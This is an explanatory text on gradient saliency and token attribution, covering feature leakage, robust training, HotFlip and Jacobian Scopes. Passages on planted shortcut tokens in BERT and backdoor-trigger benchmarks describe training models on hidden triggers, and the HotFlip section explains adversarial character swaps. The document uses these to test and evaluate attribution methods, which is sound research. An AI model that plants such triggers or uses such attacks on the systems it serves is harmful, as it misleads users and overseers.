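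The patch may therefore affect the network's output more than the design suggests, because the design determines only which pixels contain information about the class, and the network can respond to others. The patch could raise or lower the score slightly in every image without ever changing a prediction. A map that highlighted it would then be partly right about the network's computation, though misleading about which pixels are informative for the task.

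Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative parts of the image. They correct the model instead of the map, changing the weights of one layer so that an image with the unwanted feature produces the same activations as a cleaned version. They report that a single cleaned image can be enough. For BlockMNIST, removing the patch and measuring how much the score changes would help show whether the classifier relies on it. If the score hardly changes, the patch is not evidence for the prediction, and the map is misleading on that point.

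*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that could cause leakage in finite-width networks. It studies data in which each of two classes consists of several separate clusters, and proves that gradient descent gives every hidden unit for a class nearly the same weights, roughly the sum of that class's cluster centres. Such a unit reacts to the features of every cluster in the class, so its gradient includes them all, whichever cluster the input comes from. When the labels also identified the cluster, the network learned separate units and became more robust without adversarial training.

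The paper is about robustness and does not examine saliency maps. Its proofs also require the input to have far more dimensions than the data has clusters. But it suggests a simple experiment, which is to train on BlockMNIST with labels such as "0 at the top" and "0 at the bottom". If averaging causes the leakage, these labels should reduce it.

### Why robust models have different gradients

Srinivas and colleagues proved that an ideal classifier's gradients are zero for parts of the image unrelated to the class. They also studied why robust networks come closer to this ideal. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and researchers call this part the data manifold. A small change to a photograph stays on the manifold if it produces another plausible photograph, and leaves it if it adds noise that no photograph would contain.

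For very small noise, the change in the output is the gradient multiplied by the noise. The share of the expected squared change that comes from off-manifold noise therefore equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If the gradient is (3, 4) and only changes in the first direction stay on the manifold, that share is 16/25, or 64%. If off-manifold noise doesn't change a network's output, the network's gradient must point towards plausible changes to the image.

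They also use a penalty on the gradient's length to argue why robust training has this effect. Shrinking the part of the gradient on the manifold makes the classes harder to separate, but shrinking the part off the manifold does not, so the network loses its sensitivity to unnatural noise first. They don't regard this as a proof, but their experiments support it.

Strengthening the robustness objective for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 reduced sensitivity to off-manifold noise but left sensitivity to on-manifold changes about the same. Still stronger objectives also reduced on-manifold sensitivity, and accuracy dropped steeply. At an intermediate level of robustness, the gradients most closely resembled the changes that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would apply to make the image more probable. Making a network more robust therefore does not always improve its maps.

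In an experiment closer to the question of evidence, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter A, unrelated to the class, to images of digits, and then added noise to either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the robust network. The same reasoning may explain the BlockMNIST maps. No training image contains two digits, so adding faint pen strokes over the patch moves the image off the manifold, and robust training would make the network insensitive to them.

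This explanation is limited for large image collections with many varied classes, where the background is often informative about the class. Every part of an image may then be relevant, so even an ideal classifier's gradient could cover the whole image.

### Better explanations or different models

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, show that robust training affects the maps by selecting a different classifier. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the worst small change lowers a score by about

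ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

Training against such changes therefore acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which favours gradients with few nonzero entries. In the example with ten numbers, the sum is 5 for f and 1.5 for r, although both classify every input correctly with a score of 1 or −1.

Lunk and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained with an objective closely related to adversarial training. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In this limit, the networks approach a classifier that has the highest possible accuracy and, among all such classifiers, minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. The sparse map is therefore a property of the classifier that the training objective produces in the limit.

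At the budgets used in practice, the robust model may also be much less accurate. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the gradient maps were. The index is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a few pixels account for almost all of the total.

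| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points while the maps became only slightly more concentrated. Adversarial training made the maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. But on all three datasets, the maps changed more relative to the change in the class scores, so a map could change even when the scores hardly changed. Blurring the activations in an early layer partly corrected this.

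In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred robust networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings can't show whether the networks relied on the highlighted pixels. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a steady map can also highlight a misleading region.

The experiments with robust models support a limited defence of gradients. In a model that doesn't respond to small changes away from the evidence, sensitivity and evidence largely coincide, and a saliency map can show both. But a hospital that uses an ordinary classifier can't find out what that classifier relied on by training a robust one and examining the robust model's map. It could instead use the robust model for its decisions and accept any loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret found that a smoother network's gradients predicted an ordinary network's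 behaviour better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This suggests that the robust model's map may still be a useful approximation, but the hospital would need to test it against the model in use.

### Evidence planted in different places

Researchers can test whether a map shows the evidence by planting known evidence in the input. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a set of chest X-rays with an added patch of noise that indicates the diagnosis, which makes the rest of the X-ray a distraction. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* plants a trigger, then replaces the highlighted pixels with those from the same image without the trigger instead of blanking them. This reduces how much the shape of the mask can reveal.

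A test can detect feature leakage only if the planted evidence appears in different places across images. The BlockMNIST control shows that ordinary gradients can pass when the position is fixed. An experimenter could put a trigger at random positions in ordinary photographs, train a standard network and confirm that removing the trigger changes the score while altering the other possible positions does not. If the saliency map for a photograph were bright at all the possible positions, it would be a poor guide to the evidence in that photograph. Small changes at the empty positions would then show whether the map correctly indicated the score's local sensitivity there.

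## What a gradient means for words and tokens

Brightening a pixel by one grey level produces another photograph, but a writer can only delete "good" or replace it with another word, not increase it by 1%. A token's embedding is a list of numbers that can change slightly, so researchers differentiate a language model's output with respect to those numbers. However, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies only 100,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nearly every vector close to one of those points doesn't correspond to any token.

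The derivative at "good" therefore describes inputs that no text can produce. It applies to real text only if it predicts the effect of a jump to another token's vector, or to whatever vector represents a missing word. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) avoids this problem by not using derivatives. It replaces a token with its nearest neighbours among real tokens and tests whether the model's responses change by more than their ordinary random variation.

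### One number per token

Each token's gradient is a vector with as many entries as its embedding, but a heatmap shows only one number per token. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, −2) and the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding is (2, 1). Researchers reduce such a vector to one number in three main ways.

| Reduction | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | √(2² + 1²) | 2.24 | Sensitivity: the steepest rise in the score per unit of distance |
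| Dot product with the embedding | 1 × 2 + (−2) × 1 | 0 | Estimated contribution relative to a vector of zeros |
| Swap to the token at (0, 1) | (0 − 1) × 2 + (1 + 2) × 1 | +1 | Estimated change in the score if that token replaces this one |

The gradient's length needs no baseline and has no sign. A step of 0.1 in the direction that raises the score fastest increases it by about 0.22, and a step the opposite way lowers it by as much. Some studies instead add up the absolute values of the entries, which gives 3 here, or average the entries, which gives 1.5. The average is an odd choice because it describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning.

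The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding's dimensions. Here it is zero, so this token appears to contribute nothing even though the score is sensitive to it. The swap estimate compares the token with a real word instead. If the token at (0, 1) is the baseline, the current token's estimated contribution is −1.

Both estimates assume that the slope stays the same over a long distance. The swap in the example covers a distance of 3.16, which is more than the length of the embedding.

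### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used swap estimates to attack text classifiers. It represented each character as a list with a 1 at the character's place in the alphabet and zeros elsewhere. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, so the estimated change in the model's error is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position, whereas exact values would require a separate run for each replacement.

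Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". With a search that recalculated the gradient after each change, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. A word-based classifier of film reviews was much harder to attack. The researchers allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and with one or two swaps they could change the label of 2% of the correctly classified reviews.

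An attack needs only a few good candidates to succeed, so its success doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked the estimates while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. For 50 directions, they tried swaps from among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which helped.

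Within this group, swaps near the top of the ranking helped barely more often than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, swaps with favourable estimates were more likely to help. The estimates also undervalued many useful punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient therefore contains enough information about real replacements to guide a search that then runs the model on each candidate, but it is too noisy to predict the effect of a particular replacement.

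*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula in a different search, for token replacements that would make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a second model.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

The early experiments on text explanations used networks that predate today's language models. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, with recurrent networks such as GRUs and LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update a memory.

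In one test, a network classified texts by topic, each made of ten sentences drawn at random from newsgroup posts on 20 topics. An explanation scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a post on the predicted topic. In another test, networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation scored a hit if its top-ranked word was the verb's subject. The table shows the share of hits. For the verb test, it includes only correct predictions.

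| Method | Topics, convolutional | Topics, GRU | Topics, LSTM | Verbs, GRU | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gradient length | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Dot product | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

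On the convolutional network, the dot product did as well as layer-wise relevance propagation. Poerner and colleagues expected this because the network used ReLU units, for which the two methods are nearly equivalent. On the LSTM, the dot product was 20 percentage points behind in the topic test. The researchers had suspected that the LSTM's units were saturated, meaning so strongly activated that small changes had little effect. Integrated gradients should have helped with saturation, but it raised the result only from 0.59 to 0.60.

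The gradient's length did worse than the dot product in every column, and in the topic test on the LSTM it was barely better than choosing a random word. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a sign. A mixed document contains words that count against the predicted topic, and their gradients can be as long as those of words that count for it. Those long gradients may correctly measure sensitivity, but only evidence for the prediction counts in this test.

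### Planted tokens

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, came to a very different conclusion about gradient length. They made up new tokens, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts and set the labels according to those tokens, so they knew which tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In a second, that token counted only if another special token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

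They added these examples to three datasets: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Networks trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly, while those trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. So, as far as anyone can tell from outside the networks, the planted tokens were the evidence. The table shows precision, the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The three numbers in each cell are for SST2, IMDB and toxicity.

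| Network | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT | Dot product | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM | Dot product | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |

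On BERT, an early transformer, the gradient's length found nearly all the planted tokens, while the dot product missed about half or more of them in most settings. On the LSTM, the dot product did better in all but two settings, one of which was a tie.

The results differ from those of Poerner and colleagues partly because the tests differ. A planted example has one decisive clue and little evidence against it, so ignoring the gradient's sign does no harm. The network also matters, since the gradient's length did much worse on the LSTM with the same data. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

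That doesn't explain why the dot product fails on BERT. A possible reason is a normalisation step near the input, which subtracts the average of each token's vector and rescales the result to a standard size. Shrinking the vector by 10% just before this step has almost no effect on anything after it. The gradient at that point is therefore almost at right angles to the vector, so their dot product is close to zero however important the token is. Adding the same amount to every entry of the vector has no effect either, so the average of the gradient's entries is also close to zero.

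The results fit this explanation if Bastings and colleagues computed gradients before the normalisation. Averaging the entries gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as the dot product in all nine settings, as expected if scaling the vectors along the path hardly changed the output.

### Jacobian Scopes

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary instead of choosing between two labels, so a researcher has to decide which aspect of the prediction to differentiate. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) compares three choices.

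The model's last layer produces a vector y, and each candidate token's score is the dot product of y with that token's output vector. Liu and colleagues choose a direction v and compute the gradient of v · y with respect to each input embedding. They define an input token's influence as the length of its gradient.

| Variant | Direction v | What it differentiates |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | Output vector of a chosen token | The score of that token |
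| Fisher Scope | Direction in which a small change of y most alters the probabilities | The main way the whole prediction can shift |
| Temperature Scope | Direction of y itself | The length of y, which affects how confident the prediction is |

Semantic Scope is a new name for the length of the gradient of a class score. Liu and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-3.2 1B. When the model predicted that a person was "liberal", the input with the largest gradient was "Columbia". For "conservative", it was "the South". They take this as a sign of possible political bias. The gradients show that the scores were sensitive to those words. Replacing the words would test whether the predictions depended on them.

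Fisher Scope needs an indirect approach because the change in the probabilities is zero at the present input and positive everywhere around it. Its derivative is therefore zero for every token. Liu and colleagues use the second-order term instead, which depends on the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where the rows of W are the output vectors and p contains the probabilities. The direction v is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. If only two tokens are possible, with output vectors w₁ and w₂ and probabilities P and 1 − P, the matrix reduces to

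F = P(1 − P)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ.

Its leading eigenvector points along w₁ − w₂, so Fisher Scope then measures the sensitivity of the difference between the two scores. With a large vocabulary, one direction can't capture all the sensitivity. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the leading direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity to changes in y, on average. When models from the same family translated Dante, Fisher Scope linked "world" to the single Italian word "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word translation, it found influence from several Italian words.

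Temperature Scope uses the fact that doubling y doubles every score. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Liu and colleagues applied the method to sequences of numbers. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a series from the chaotic Lorenz system, the most influential numbers lay in earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. This supports the suggestion that language models forecast such series by finding a similar pattern and copying what came next. For random walks, which have no recurring pattern, recent numbers had more influence. Interpreting the result as confidence assumes that the scores keep the same proportions, but changing a word usually alters the proportions too.

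### Removal tests on language models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether these sensitivities predict the effect of removing tokens. They had six models, with one to four billion parameters, predict the last word of a story passage (from the LAMBADA dataset) and the last word of a German-to-English translation. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A fall of 1.30 leaves about a quarter of the original probability. The table shows average falls over 1,000 passages for four of the twelve combinations of model and task.

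| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient × input, by length | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

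Plain gradient length (the Semantic Scope row) did far better than random removal in all twelve combinations and beat integrated gradients in seven. Plain gradients did much worse in most of the removal tests on photographs. Gradient length is therefore a useful guide to which tokens these models' predictions depend on, even though it measures sensitivity to changes that no text can produce.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient × input in ten of the twelve combinations, but by at most 0.16. Liu and colleagues chose the winners using the same passages on which they then tested the differences. They also reduced the output of both rival methods to vector lengths, so the experiment does not test the usual signed contributions. In the example with (1, −2) and (2, 1), multiplying entry by entry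 gives (2, −2), which has length 2.83, while the dot product is 0.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results of deletion tests also depend on how one deletes a token, so only tests with the same replacement are comparable. When Liu and colleagues used the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros, the Scopes still outperformed the other methods on LLaMA and Qwen. On Gemma-3 4B, the differences between methods nearly disappeared for stories. For translation, Temperature Scope went from the worst of the five methods to the best.

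Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of integrated gradients to the path along which it averages gradients. Near the baseline of zeros, the input doesn't resemble text, and the model's attention concentrates on the earliest tokens regardless of their meaning. The gradients there are also large, so they dominate the average. *GrAInS* (2025) used gradients for a different purpose, choosing the tokens from which to build vectors that steer a model's behaviour, and still found integrated gradients the most reliable of several gradient methods.

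Gradients did less well against methods designed to predict removals. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied which parts of a document or of a model's own reasoning influenced its answer, using Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They scored each token by the sum of its absolute derivatives, then removed the top five tokens or sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. They also removed random sets and checked whether the summed scores predicted the answer's probability.

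Their own method combines the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It consistently beat the gradient on both measures, but it had an advantage, because it used the results of 64,000 removals of the same kind to learn how to combine the weights. Once trained, it ran more than eight times faster than a single backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B, so speed is no longer a clear reason to use gradients.

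Gradients work less well on some texts than on others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing tokens. The paper's own method did best on all three datasets. All the competing methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words express the same opinion. More generally, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that a gradient can mispredict the effect of removing tokens because it misses the curvature between the full text and the text with tokens masked. The words of praise in a review may also be redundant, like the car's two wheels in the earlier example.

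### Which disputes carry over from images

Choosing a baseline is at least as hard for text as for images, because no vector represents the absence of a word as naturally as a black image represents the absence of light. Bastings and colleagues tested three baselines for integrated gradients on BERT. In short reviews, precision in finding a single planted token was 0.29 with a zero vector, 0.71 with BERT's mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. In long reviews, it was 0.59, 0.99 and 0.28, so the padding token went from best to worst.

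Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to class scores also applies here. It probably matters more, because training with Adam can add a shared quantity to every score. Semantic Scope includes that quantity, but Fisher Scope does not. Fisher Scope had the larger fall in all twelve of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.14. We would expect this if the objection is right, although Fisher Scope also differs in taking all the likely tokens into account.

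In an older experiment by Poerner and colleagues on positive and negative restaurant reviews, the dot product scored 0.86 on the convolutional network when they differentiated the class score and 0.95 when they differentiated the probability. They suggest that with only two classes, a network can store part of its evidence for one class in the other class's score. With 20 newsgroup topics, differentiating the class score did better, 0.89 against 0.81. Bastings and colleagues saw no difference for plain gradients, but their networks computed the probability from a single score, so the two gradients pointed in the same direction and had to rank the tokens identically.

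The argument that a gradient is an exact local model applies mostly to older convolutional networks with ReLU units, because it does not hold for attention.

Feature leakage, the tendency of a gradient to highlight places where evidence could have been, seems less serious in at least one text model, BERT. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens at random positions, so leakage could have produced large gradients at many ordinary words, but BERT's largest gradients were almost always at the planted tokens. Perhaps a slight change to an ordinary word's embedding does not bring it close enough to a planted token's embedding for BERT to respond. The test covered only the top-ranked tokens, so it could have missed weaker leakage.

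Robust training may help text models less than it helps image models. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of articles against an ordinary classifier. Training the classifier to withstand small changes to its character embeddings reduced the success rate to 87%, while training it on real character swaps reduced it to 69%. A text model can therefore become less sensitive to small changes in its embeddings and still respond strongly to changes a writer could make to the text.
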